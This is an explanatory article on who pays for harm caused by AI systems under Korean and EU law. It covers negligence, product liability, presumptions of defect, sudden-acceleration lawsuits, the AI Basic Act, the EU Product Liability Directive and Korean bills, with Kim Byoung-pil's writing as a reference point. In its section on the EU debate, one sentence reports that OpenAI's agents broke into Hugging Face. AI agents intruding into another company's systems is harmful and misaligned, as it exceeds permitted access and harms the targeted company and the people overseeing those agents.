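# Kim Byoung-pil on liability for harms caused by AI systems

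## Kim Byoung-pil's career, writing and public statements

Liability law decides who pays when an AI system injures someone or costs them money. Several parties could often be liable. If a diagnostic program misses a tumour, the patient might blame the developer (the company that built the program), the deployer (the hospital that put it to use) or the user (the physician who acted on its output). Korean law has not settled the point. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Healthcare 2025*, describe responsibility for harmful AI-based medical decisions as an unresolved question between physician, developer and provider. (This Kim is Eui Seok Kim of the law firm Kim & Chang, not Kim Byoung-pil.) Driverless cars raise the same difficulty. Asia Business Daily's *Who Is Responsible in the Era Without Drivers?* describes Korean talks on a new category of company, the driving service provider.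 One key issue in those talks is how to determine responsibility from accident data.

Kim Byoung-pil (김병필, also written Byoungpil Kim) is a Korean lawyer and a professor at KAIST, a leading Korean science and technology university, who works on AI, data and law. A limited search found no column, article or testimony in which Kim says who should pay for harm from AI. One may exist in KAIST's repository, the JoongAng Ilbo newspaper's archive, Korean law journals or hearing records. The lack of a statement on this question in the texts below is not evidence of Kim's view.

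### Three ways to decide who pays

Under negligence, or fault liability, the victim must prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The patient with the missed tumour would have to show, for example, that the physician accepted a result that a competent colleague would have questioned, or that the developer skipped tests that would have exposed the error. The outcome can depend heavily on who has the burden of proof, the duty to prove a disputed fact, because that party loses if the evidence leaves the fact unclear. AI makes this burden hard for the victim to meet, because the developer or the deployer usually holds the test results and logs that could settle the matter.

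Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect in its product, however careful it was. The victim must still show that a defect caused the injury, although Korean courts have made causation easier to prove since a Supreme Court ruling in 2000, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025). 김윤명 (2023), a different author from Kim Byoung-pil, argued in *제조물책임 범위의 확장* ("Expansion of Product Liability") that Korea's statute covers movable goods and so excludes software and AI, which are intangible. The European Union has since revised its Product Liability Directive to include both, according to *블랙박스 AI 의료에 대한 유럽연합과 미국 불법행위법의 대응* (2025), a Korean article on opaque medical AI.

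The remaining option is a new regime made for AI. It could impose strict liability, under which a nuclear plant operator in many countries is liable for an accident even if no one was careless. A milder version keeps fault as the test but adds a rebuttable presumption: once the victim proves certain facts, the court assumes another fact unless the opponent disproves it. Asia Business Daily's *AI-Related Damages Require Presumption of Causation* reported that legal scholars proposed something similar at an international meeting in June 2025. Courts would presume negligence or causation under certain conditions, and disclosure orders would make businesses hand over technical information. Korea has had a bill on AI liability since at least February 2023, translated in Digital Policy Alert's *Korea* (2023).

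### Career

Kim came to AI law from engineering and commercial legal practice. Kim's KAIST faculty profile, *김병필 (Kim, ByoungPil)*, lists a degree in electrical engineering from Seoul National University in 2004, then legal training at the Supreme Court's Judicial Research and Training Institute, which Kim completed summa cum laude in February 2009. Kim joined the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee the following month and stayed until February 2018, with a spell at its Vietnamese practice from June 2015. The work was mostly acquisitions, foreign investment and international arbitration, including a royalty dispute between the Korean research institute ETRI and an English technology company. None of the matters named in the profile involves a claim over an injury or a defective product. Kim's courses at KAIST cover licence agreements, and mergers and restructuring. The profile lists Kim as a visiting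 professor, but it seems to date from about 2021, so the rank may have changed.

Kim also sits on the Expert Group on AI, Data and Privacy of the OECD, an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy. The OECD's biography, *Byoungpil Kim*, describes Kim as an authority on data privacy in AI with a particular interest in fairness. It credits Kim with an instrumental part in drafting the guideline on AI fairness for financial institutions from Korea's Financial Services Commission and the Korean Copyright Commission's guidebook on generative AI and copyright. Because public bodies issued these documents, their wording is weak evidence of Kim's personal views, and neither is a sound basis for attributing a theory of accident compensation to Kim.

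### Articles and columns, 2019 to 2023

In 2019 Kim and 전정현 published *인공지능과 법률 서비스* ("Artificial Intelligence and Legal Service in Korea"), an article on AI as a tool for lawyers, in the law journal *Justice*. Firms abroad were already automating legal research, contract review and due diligence, and the two judged that Korea had fallen well behind. They blamed a shortage of data and the lack of a common problem for computer scientists to compete on. They proposed giving researchers access to judgments and contracts and setting standard research tasks, such as predicting the outcome of a case or drafting a mediation proposal. The abstract does not address who is responsible for a wrong prediction.

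The text closest to the liability debate is *How not to abuse AI*, a newspaper column of 29 November 2021 about recommendation systems, the software that chooses which videos or books to show a person. Kim complained that these systems feed people views they already hold, so that they seldom meet an argument that could change their minds. Citing a Google researcher's report, Kim wrote that YouTube's system is designed both to keep users watching and to make them like and share what they see. Kim linked this to the worry that AI recommendations deepen social division, but accepted that nobody could find anything in the mass of online data without AI.

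Some experts wanted operators to publish how their systems work so that society could monitor them. Kim called the idea well-intended but warned that people could abuse the information to win fame, manipulate public interest or raise advertising revenue. Kim gave the example of Google's search engine, which at first ranked pages by the number of links from other sites. After a research paper made the method public, some people began to earn money by pushing sites up the ranking, and website owners traded links to raise their own sites. Google eventually stopped sharing its method. Kim proposed no rule in place of publication, wrote that the problem has no easy answer, and ended the column by hoping that recommendation systems will develop in a more open-minded direction.

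Kim does not discuss courts, so it is unclear whether that worry also counts against disclosure that a court orders for one lawsuit. The column appeared ten months before the European Commission proposed disclosure orders for AI claims, and the comparison with them is the present author's.

The worry seems weak for most injury cases. Google's trouble arose because anyone could read the paper, the method stayed in use, and website owners could easily change what it measured. A patient who obtains a diagnostic program's test records can do nothing comparable, because the injury has already happened and the scan cannot be changed. A court can also restrict the records to the lawyers and experts in the case.

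The worry is stronger for systems meant to catch people who are trying to evade them. Suppose a bank's fraud filter wrongly freezes a customer's account, and a court orders the bank to reveal which signals triggered it. If those signals leak or appear in the judgment, fraudsters can adapt and the filter gets worse for everyone. Even then, Kim's point better supports sealing the records, or letting a neutral expert examine them, than refusing disclosure, since refusal would leave the customer with a burden of proof and no way to meet it. A rebuttable presumption would ease the conflict, because the bank could choose between revealing its signals to contest the claim and keeping them secret at the risk of losing. A company may also resist disclosure by claiming trade secrets, an objection Kim does not consider in his column.

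Kim's column of 26 September 2023, *Artificial intelligence everywhere*, discussed privacy in the home. Useful household AI has to observe who visits and what the residents do, and Kim recalled a case in which hackers got into an apartment's indoor security camera and its footage leaked. Kim proposed processing data inside the home or company instead of sending it to a data centre, and building smaller models that run on cheap hardware and use little power. Kim did not say who should compensate a household after a leak. The column also did not return to the argument about publishing algorithms, so it gives no sign that Kim had changed position since 2021. Both columns predate Korea's general AI statute, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026 (Park 2026, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*).

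## How Korean law divides liability for AI harm

The AI Basic Act contains no right to compensation, so a Korean court would decide the missed-tumour case under older, general law, namely the Civil Act's negligence rules and the Product Liability Act.

### Negligence under the Civil Act

Article 750 of the Civil Act requires anyone who unlawfully harms another person, intentionally or negligently, to compensate them. It applies to developers, hospitals and physicians. It also covers harm caused by software as well as machinery, because liability depends on what people did, whatever kind of thing caused the harm.

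The difficulty is again the burden of proof. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), whose Korean chapter is by Kim's former firm, Bae, Kim & Lee, says system logs and companies' internal controls are likely to matter a great deal in such disputes. But Korea has no American-style discovery, in which each side must open its files to the other. According to Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2025 Comparisons* (2025), a party can ask the court to order someone to produce a document, but the request must identify the document, its contents, its holder and the facts it would prove. A patient who has never seen a developer's test files may struggle to identify the right one.

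Article 756 makes an employer liable for harm that an employee causes in the course of work. The employer is not liable if it took due care in choosing and supervising the employee, or if the harm would have happened anyway, though courts rarely accept these defences. The patient can therefore sue the hospital for the physician's mistake. But the article applies only if a human employee did something wrong, and Korean law does not recognise AI as a legal person. If the physician acted reasonably and only the program was wrong, the patient would have to show that the hospital itself was at fault, for example by buying a program unsuited to its patients.

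A court might extend the employer rule to AI by analogy. In Asia Business Daily's *Han Moon-cheol's Difficult AI Autonomous Vehicle Accidents... Insurance Industry Must Prepare*, Hwang Hyun-ah of the Korea Insurance Research Institute thought it highly likely that insurers would be responsible for AI that recruits customers illegally, since they are already responsible for employees who do so. This forecast covers only the insurance industry and does not settle a hospital's liability for harm caused by its software.

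Under Article 760, people who jointly cause harm through wrongful acts are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the whole award from any one of them, and they settle their shares among themselves. They are liable even if they planned nothing together, provided their acts combined to cause the same loss. For example, a developer might release a badly tested program and a physician might accept its result without looking at the scan. If several people acted wrongfully and nobody can tell whose act caused the damage, all of them are liable except those who prove that their own act was not the cause. A patient must still show that someone acted wrongfully.

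The victim's own carelessness reduces the award. This rule comes from Article 396, on breach of contract, and Article 763 extends it to claims for wrongful acts. When several wrongdoers are liable, courts usually weigh the victim's fault against all of them together and make a single reduction.

### Defective products

The Product Liability Act, in force since July 2002, covers death, injury and damage to property other than the defective product itself. A bank customer wrongly refused a loan because of a faulty credit model would probably recover nothing under the Act and would have to rely on negligence or contract law.

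The Act treats importers and companies that put their own name on a product as manufacturers. A patient hurt by a foreign-made device can therefore sue the Korean importer, which may then recover its loss from the original maker. Companies liable under the Act for the same damage are jointly and severally liable.

The original text of the Act defines three kinds of defect, and adds a general category for products that lack the safety people can ordinarily expect:

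- A manufacturing defect exists when a product is unsafe because it departs from its intended design, whatever care the manufacturer took. A corrupted copy of a diagnostic model on one hospital's scanner would be an example.
- A design defect exists when the manufacturer could have reduced or avoided the danger by adopting a reasonable alternative design. A patient might argue that the developer trained its model on too few scans of dense tissue when more were available.
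- A labelling defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced or avoided the harm. The developer might have known that its program often misses small tumours and not told hospitals.

Lawyers usually call this regime strict liability, as Chambers does, but for AI the Act is less strict than that term suggests. Most complaints about a model would concern its design or warnings, and the tests for both depend on what was reasonable, so the parties would still argue over much of what they would in a negligence case.

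A manufacturer has four defences. It can prove that it did not supply the product, that the science and technology of the time could not have revealed the defect, or that the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. A supplier of parts or raw materials can also prove that the defect resulted from following the manufacturer's specifications. A manufacturer loses every defence except non-supply if it learned of the defect after the sale, or should have, and did not take suitable steps to prevent harm. This limit could matter a great deal for AI, since developers often receive error reports from customers for years after a sale. A developer that learned its model was missing tumours and left it unchanged could not defend itself by proving that the defect was undetectable at the time of sale.

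Chambers reports two Supreme Court rulings that widen the reach of the Product Liability Act. In 2022 the court let a poultry farm claim against a drug company after traces of a veterinary medicine made the farm's eggs unsaleable. The company should have foreseen the use and warned the farm. The ruling means that a business customer, such as a hospital, can also rely on the Act. In 2023 the court sent back a case about equipment that had leaked ozone into a fruit store, because the lower courts had considered only the Civil Act. The Product Liability Act takes precedence where both apply, even if the claimant never mentioned it.

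### Software supplied on its own

The Act defines a product as a manufactured or processed movable object, including one built into something else. A scanner is plainly a product. If faulty software makes the scanner unsafe, the patient can treat the whole machine as defective without having to settle how the law classifies the software.

A program that a hospital downloads or uses over the internet is harder to classify. The Civil Act defines things as physical objects, electricity and other natural forces that people can control, and code on a remote server does not clearly fit that definition. 김윤명, in *EU 제조물책임지침 개정안(Proposal)의 주요 내용과 시사점*, again treated software as outside the Act and found it unclear who is responsible for a faulty update or a defective machine-learning algorithm. Chambers expects the courts to decide whether self-driving software is a product.

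The argument for including software is that the same code can miss the same tumour whether it runs in a scanner or is used through a browser, and the patient has no say in how the hospital bought it. However, the legislature chose the word "movable", and a court that applied it to online services would be making a large change that lawmakers could make themselves. According to Chambers' AI guide, until the question is settled, courts can be expected to judge AI supplied as a service under negligence or breach of contract. Korea also has special laws on approving and monitoring AI-based medical software, as Choi and colleagues note, but these do not settle the question because a program can need approval as a medical product without being a movable object.

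### The presumption of a defect, tested on sudden acceleration

A 2017 amendment added Article 3-2, which creates a rebuttable presumption for victims who cannot explain technically what went wrong. The victim must prove three facts:

- the harm occurred while the product was in normal use;
- its cause lay within the manufacturer's practical control;
- such harm does not ordinarily occur without a defect.

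The court then presumes both that the product was defective when supplied and that the defect caused the harm. The manufacturer can still win by proving another cause. The article largely codified the approach the Supreme Court had taken since its 2000 ruling.

Claims of sudden unintended acceleration, in which a driver reports that the car sped up by itself, show how much this helps. They resemble AI cases because the alleged fault is often electronic and the manufacturer understands the system far better than the victim does.

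Official data on sudden acceleration give claimants little support. Transport authority data in Asia Business Daily's *201 Sudden Acceleration Accidents Over 6 Years... Manufacturer Defect Acknowledgment Is '0'* list 201 reports, none of which led to an acknowledged manufacturer defect. The Korea Times' *Forensic agency conducts record no. of 'unintended speeding' car crash analysis* (2024) reports that the National Forensic Service analysed 105 claimed cases in 2023 and 114 from January to October 2024, and traced none of the 2024 crashes to a vehicle defect. Daum News' *No evidence of 'unintended acceleration' in cars* (2024) reported an analysis of 364 alleged incidents, none of which had enough evidence to confirm the claim. These counts may overlap, so they cannot be added together, and none of them is a count of lawsuits. They are consistent with drivers pressing the wrong pedal, but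 also with some electronic faults leaving no trace in the wreckage.

Claimants have done almost as badly in court. Asia Business Daily's *Sudden Acceleration Suspicions Occur Annually but Rarely Acknowledged*, from July 2024, described an unusual appeal win against BMW and a first-instance loss against Volvo, and noted that no Supreme Court ruling had yet confirmed a manufacturer's liability. In 2025, the Supreme Court (대법원) reversed what seems to be the BMW judgment in *2020다263758 손해배상(기)*, although the published text hides the carmaker's name.

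The facts strongly favoured the claimants, although there was no recording of the pedals. On a clear morning in May 2018, a 66-year-old woman was driving on an expressway at 80 to 100 km/h with her husband beside her. The car then travelled about 300 metres along the hard shoulder at more than 200 km/h, with its engine roaring and hazard lights flashing, before it hit a guardrail and fell. Both died. The driver had no notable health problems and no record of speeding fines. In 2020 the appeal court found that she had been driving normally, presumed a defect and held the importer liable to the couple's children.

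The Supreme Court held that the family had to prove the driver had not pressed the accelerator by mistake. A video or other record of the pedals could have shown this directly. Without one, the family needed circumstantial evidence strong enough to rule out a mistake, and her good record and the strangeness of the crash were not enough. The car had burned out, nobody could establish where the acceleration began, and there was no sign of earlier trouble in that car or others of its type. Other drivers' dashboard cameras showed that her brake lights were off for about the last ten seconds. The appeal court had reasoned that an engine fault might have stiffened the brake pedal, but the Supreme Court said this link had not been established. It sent the case back for a new hearing.

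In May 2025, a family in Gangneung lost a lawsuit seeking 920 million won from KG Mobility over a December 2022 crash that killed a 12-year-old boy in a car his grandmother was driving. Asia Business Daily's *First On-Site Driving Reenactment and Testimony from ECU Expert in Korea* reported that the evidence included a driving re-enactment at the site and testimony from an expert on the car's electronic control unit. But the court thought it more likely that the grandmother had mistaken the accelerator for the brake. The family said it would appeal. In Asia Business Daily's *Need to Amend the Law So That Manufacturers Determine the Cause*, Yeom Geonwoong, a professor of police administration, regretted the result but expected the appeal to fail too.

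These claims therefore tend to fail on the question of normal use. Kim & Chang, the law firm that wrote Chambers' product liability chapter, says courts often accept a manufacturer's argument about normal use but rarely accept one about the other two facts. The firm defends carmakers, among others, so it should know which arguments work. According to Etoday's *급발진 입증 부담 낮춘 '도현이법', 정무위 소위 통과* (2026), a National Assembly subcommittee approved a bill on 1 December 2026 that would drop the requirement about the manufacturer's control. Victims would still have to prove normal use.

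Someone harmed by an AI system might find that easier than these families did. Few cars film the driver's feet, but a diagnostic program can record which scan it received, what it reported and what the physician did next. This helps only if someone keeps the log and the patient can get it.

### Partly self-driving cars

The Automobile Damage Compensation Guarantee Act requires the person who runs a car for their own benefit, usually the owner, to compensate for deaths and injuries the car causes. To avoid liability to a pedestrian, the owner must prove, among other things, that the car had no structural defect or malfunction. The pedestrian therefore does not have to find out whether the driver or the car was at fault, and compulsory insurance usually pays the compensation.

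A 2020 amendment kept this arrangement for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but need a human ready to take over. The insurer pays the victim first. If a defect caused the accident, the insurer can then recover the money from whoever is legally liable for it, such as the carmaker. Any dispute over a defect therefore takes place after the victim has been paid, between two companies with lawyers and engineers. The amendment also provided for on-board recording of self-driving data and a committee to investigate accidents.

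Korea does not yet have comparable rules for Level 4 cars, which need no human driver within the area or conditions they are built for. A law in force since 20 March 2025 covers their certification and operating permits, and Chambers expects the courts to face new product liability questions once the cars are on the road. Diagnostic software also has no equivalent of the motor insurer that pays first.

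### What the AI Basic Act adds

The AI Basic Act regulates businesses before harm occurs. Article 31 requires them to tell people when a product or service uses generative AI or high-impact AI, the Act's term for systems that can seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights. Article 32 imposes safety duties for systems trained with more computing power than a government decree specifies, a threshold that a specialised tumour detector is unlikely to reach. Article 34, which matters more to the patient, requires businesses that supply high-impact AI to manage risks, protect users, make results explainable as far as they can and keep records of what they did.

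None of these articles gives a victim a claim for damages, but they could affect how a court decides one. In Chambers' AI guide, practising lawyers predict that the duties on high-impact AI will become an important benchmark when courts decide whether a business took reasonable care. The prediction is sensible, since a judge deciding what a careful developer would have done will naturally look at what a statute required developers to do.

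A patient who proves a breach must still connect it to the injury. A hospital's failure to investigate repeated reports of missed tumours might explain a missed tumour, but its failure to tell patients that it uses AI seldom would. A developer that complied could still be liable, because the defence for following legal requirements applies only where the requirement itself caused the defect. Chambers points out that the businesses the Act regulates are not always the ones that owe compensation. A hospital that only uses a bought-in program may have few duties under the Act and still be liable for its physician's negligence. Choi and colleagues also expected the Act to have a somewhat limited effect on liability in medical care.

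The science ministry has allowed a one-year grace period before it imposes sanctions, and it had imposed none by May 2026. But the duties took effect in January, so a court could probably consider a breach committed during the grace period.

No Korean court is known to have applied these statutes to harm caused by AI. As of 21 May 2026, Chambers had found no significant Korean precedents on AI, and a limited search found no judgment from the months up to December on compensation for AI harm. How courts will apply the statutes to AI therefore has to be inferred from cases about cars, drugs and fruit stores.

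### The missed tumour in figures

Suppose diagnostic software misses a tumour, the physician accepts the result, and the delay in treatment costs the patient 100 million won. The patient also skipped a follow-up visit that might have caught the tumour sooner, and the court attributes 10% of the loss to the missed visit. The developer and the hospital owe the patient 90 million won, jointly and severally.

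The court assigns 60% of the liability to the developer and 40% to the hospital, or 54 million and 36 million won. The patient can still collect all 90 million from the hospital, which can then recover 54 million from the developer. If the hospital had paid only 50 million, it could recover 14 million, the amount above its own share. A contract between the two could change what they owe each other, for instance if the hospital had agreed to cover the developer's losses, but it could not reduce what the patient receives.

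| Situation (million won) | Patient receives | Developer bears | Hospital bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both liable, shares 60 and 40 | 90 | 54 | 36 |
| No defect or developer negligence proved, physician negligent | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| No defect or negligence proved against anyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Physician ignored a warning, shares 20 and 80 | 90 | 18 | 72 |
| Both liable at 60 and 40, developer insolvent and pays nothing | 90 | 0 | 90 |

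Proving a defect could be harder here than in a car case, even with a perfect log. A car that speeds up by itself has plainly malfunctioned. A program that finds 95 tumours in every 100 will miss five while working exactly as its maker intended, so the patient may be unable to show that such a miss does not ordinarily occur without a defect. The patient could instead try to prove a design defect directly, perhaps by showing that a reasonable change to the training data would have caught this tumour. If that fails and the developer was not negligent, who bears the loss depends on whether the physician was negligent. If so, the hospital alone owes the full 90 million. If the physician reasonably relied on the program, the patient bears the whole loss.

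Suppose the program had warned that the scan was too blurred to read reliably, and the physician went ahead anyway. The hospital's share would rise, to an assumed 80% in the table, and the patient would still receive 90 million. If the court decided that the warning made the program reasonably safe, the developer would not be liable and the hospital would owe the full amount. The hospital could then seek a contribution from the physician, although Korean courts often limit what an employer can recover from its staff.

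The developer's insolvency hurts the hospital first, because the hospital pays the patient 90 million and then has a claim for 54 million against the developer. If the insolvency proceedings paid creditors 10%, the hospital would get back 5.4 million. The patient is protected only because a solvent party was also liable. If the physician had acted reasonably, the developer alone would have owed the 90 million, and the patient would have received 9 million.

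## European and Korean proposals for new liability rules, 2018 to 2026

European law had similar gaps when the European Commission evaluated the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive in 2018. It was unclear whether the directive covered software, and victims struggled to prove defects in complicated products. Later proposals differed on who should pay and how much victims should have to prove.

### The Parliament's draft of 2020

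On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation on civil liability for AI, and attached a draft. The Parliament cannot introduce legislation itself, so the draft had no legal force. It was aimed at two kinds of operator. A frontend operator, such as a hospital, controls the use of a system and benefits from it. A backend operator, which would often be the developer, defines the technology's features and supplies data and continuing support.

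The draft would have made operators strictly liable for harm caused by AI on a list of high-risk systems. The patient with the missed tumour would have had to prove that the program had harmed them, but not that anyone was careless. The operator could have avoided liability by proving force majeure, an extraordinary event outside its control. The draft also required operators of high-risk systems to buy insurance, and it capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some economic loss. For all other AI, liability would still have depended on fault, but the operator would have had to prove it had taken care, for example by choosing a suitable system, monitoring it and keeping it up to date.

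### The AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

The Commission chose a milder approach in September 2022, when it proposed a revised Product Liability Directive and an AI Liability Directive. The latter would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. 김윤명 described its two main tools as a presumption of causation and a right to evidence about high-risk AI.

A victim would first have asked the developer or deployer for the evidence. If it refused and the victim had shown that the claim was plausible, a court could have ordered disclosure. The court would have presumed that a defendant that defied the order had breached its duty of care.

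The victim would then have had to show that the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output, or the lack of one, led to the harm. If so, the court would have presumed the link between the breach and the output, though the defendant could have disproved it. If the system was high-risk, the defendant could also have blocked the presumption by showing that the victim had access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link.

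This might not have helped the patient much. A recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) excluded cases in which AI only gave advice and a human made the decision, and a hospital would have argued that its physician made the diagnosis. The proposal would have mattered more where software acts without review, such as when a bank's filter freezes an account.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, links the withdrawal to a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

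The argument reopened in October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, that summer. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, told the Parliament that the withdrawal had been "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the Swedish centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, who heads the Commission's technology policy, had also called the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

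Kokalari's reply is weak on compensation, because the AI Act regulates companies and does not expressly give injured people a claim. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is also good. Only natural persons can claim compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, and a developer has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service. A company hacked by a model under test would therefore have to rely on national negligence law.

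### The Product Liability Directive, step by step

The other half of the 2022 package became law in 2024. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), treats software as a product whether it runs on a device, in the cloud or as a subscription service. Information, including bare source code, is not a product. The law covers free and open-source software only if someone develops or supplies it commercially.

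The developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. A hospital that only uses a program it bought is not a manufacturer, so the patient could sue it only under national law. But a hospital is a manufacturer if it builds a model for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's program and puts the result into service.

The Directive lets victims claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It excludes property used only for work, so the poultry farm that Korea's Supreme Court allowed to claim in 2022 would have recovered nothing. The bank customer wrongly refused a loan would also fail, because the Directive does not impose liability for pure economic loss or discrimination.

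The patient must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But once the patient has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the developer must disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The developer may have to compile material into a new document, and the court can demand a version that a layperson could follow. The court can protect trade secrets by redacting documents or limiting who sees them, which would also address much of the worry about published algorithms in Kim Byoung-pil's 2021 column. National law still determines how specific a disclosure request must be, so a rule like Korea's could still partly obstruct disclosure.

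The court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, such as a legal duty to build in logging;
- an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm.

If the patient proves a defect and the harm is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes causation. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The patient must argue that this difficulty exists, but does not have to prove it or explain how the AI works.

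The developer can rebut each of these presumptions, perhaps with test results, and can dispute that proof is excessively difficult. It also avoids liability if it proves that the defect came from complying with the law, or that the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect (the development risk defence). A manufacturer can normally argue that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. Under Korean law, a manufacturer's liability for later events depends mainly on what it learned, or should have learned, after the sale.

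A program that misses five tumours in every hundred remains a hard case, because the patient must still show that it is at least likely to fall short of the safety the public is entitled to expect. Two provisions could help the patient. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider whether it failed to do so. The recitals give a smoke alarm as an example, and a patient could argue that a tumour detector is similar. Under the recitals, a warning also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the developer whose program flagged a blurred scan would have a weaker defence than under Korean law.

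### Which products, and in which countries

The Directive covers products first placed on the EU market, or put into service there, after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a correction moved this date forward by one day. Older products stay under the 1985 rules even if they injure someone years later. However, a diagnostic program sold in 2025 could come under the new rules if an update or continued learning substantially modifies it after the cutoff, because the law then treats it as newly marketed.

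Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and many will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). As of 4 December, Austria had a ministry draft but no government bill.

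If a country misses the deadline to put the Directive into national law, a victim there normally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they may not be able to read an old definition of "product" as including software.

National laws will also differ, although the Directive forbids most stricter or looser rules. Finland will continue to exclude the development risk defence, as the Directive allows. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording less demanding than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the Directive permits this.

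### When a victim can sue a Korean exporter

The Directive applies to manufacturers wherever they are based. A Korean developer is covered if it supplies its program for use on the EU market in the course of business, even free of charge, and a defect then injures someone. It can also be liable as the maker of a component, for example if a German scanner company builds the software into its machine.

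The victim can claim compensation from the Korean company, the EU importer, or any representative in the EU that the company has authorised in writing to act for it. If there is no importer or representative, a fulfilment service provider is liable. This is a firm that handles at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching the product. A distributor becomes liable if nobody can identify one of these parties in the EU and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

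Whoever pays can then seek repayment from the exporter. A contract cannot reduce what the victim receives, but it can affect who ultimately bears the loss. For example, a manufacturer can agree not to seek repayment from a small software company whose code it builds into its product. This could protect a Korean start-up that one serious injury might otherwise bankrupt.

The Directive does not determine which court can hear a claim against a company in Seoul. For defendants outside the EU, that depends largely on each country's own law, and a victim who wins may still need a Korean court to enforce the judgment. The importer will often be easier to pursue. 김윤명 urged the Korean government to help companies prepare, as they had to for Europe's data protection law.

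### Korean bills

In an early Korean bill, National Assembly member Won Yoo-chul proposed the smallest change, adding software to the Product Liability Act's definition of a product. According to 김윤명, the Assembly's reviewers accepted in November 2017 that software on a disk or inside a machine could already count as a product, but thought software supplied purely as a service could not. They also warned that a new definition would not be enough, because the Act's existing defences might exempt most software from liability. The definition has not been changed.

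The AI liability bill of 28 February 2023 went further in some respects. According to Digital Policy Alert's translation, it also covered technical standards, research and industrial promotion. Its compensation rule applied to high-risk AI, a category that a government decree would have specified from a list including AI related to human life, hiring and credit assessment. A business that developed or used such AI would have had to compensate users harmed by a breach of its duties under the bill. The rejected loan applicant might therefore have had a claim that neither the Product Liability Act nor the European Directive provides.

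The business could escape or reduce liability by proving that it had not been negligent, that its AI had not caused the damage, that it had not supplied the AI, that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, or that the defect came from following legal standards. This was therefore a fairly lenient fault rule with part of the burden of proof reversed. It also protected only users, so a pedestrian struck by a driverless car would probably have had to rely on other law.

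The bill's rules on access to evidence were more unusual. A user who suspected harm could ask the business for data without filing a lawsuit. If the business refused, a government committee could order it to comply within seven days, and the user could not use the data for any other purpose. But the bill set no fine for defying the order and created no presumption against a business that did so, which gave a company with damaging records a reason to withhold them.

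A new committee would also have mediated disputes, with 60 days to draft a settlement unless it extended the deadline. A party that did not reply within 15 days would count as having refused. The government could recommend and subsidise insurance but not require it.

The bill did not become law. Under the Korean constitution, pending bills lapse when an Assembly's term ends, and that Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The bill that a subcommittee approved on 1 December 2026 is much narrower, since it would only loosen the existing presumption of a defect.

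### The arguments for each approach

In *인공지능 활용에 따른 법적 책임과 윤리에 관한 동향* ("Legal Issues and Trends on the Responsibility and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence"), Woo Seung-ha and Kim Je-wan (2021) favour strict liability. They argue that negligence works badly when an AI's output is detached from its designer's intention and nobody can see how the system reached it. They also doubt that courts can directly apply the Civil Act's rules on employers or on dangerous structures. They want new legislation and, until it is passed, want courts to apply product liability law to AI, either directly or by analogy.

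Their test for a defect depends mainly on whether the developer faithfully followed the industry's best practice at each stage of machine learning, especially in handling biased data. This is close to testing whether the developer took reasonable care. A developer that followed best practice and still produced a program that missed the tumour might owe nothing, so the patient would gain less than the term "strict liability" suggests.

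In *Law and Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Jeong-Yoo Kim (2024) instead makes an economic case for operator liability, using a model of accidents involving fully driverless cars. The human operator decides only how much to use the car, while the manufacturer and the potential victim decide how careful to be. If the law cannot enforce a proper level of use, the best rule in this model makes the operator strictly liable and holds the manufacturer and the victim to a negligence standard.

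An invented example shows why. Suppose a trip is worth 3,000 won to the operator but has an expected accident cost of 5,000 won, even in a carefully built car. If neither the operator nor the careful manufacturer has to pay for accidents, the operator makes the trip and society loses 2,000 won. Under strict liability, the operator bears the expected cost of 5,000 won and therefore doesn't make the trip.

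This result depends heavily on the assumptions. It holds when only the operator's level of activity matters and, under joint and several liability, the manufacturer's share is also high enough. If the law can enforce a proper level of use, the best rule changes and the victim bears the remaining loss, because the model maximises total benefit rather than compensation for victims. Courts must also be able to tell whether the manufacturer was careful, which is often disputed in AI cases. The model also fits the hospital less well, since a physician can still catch the program's mistake.

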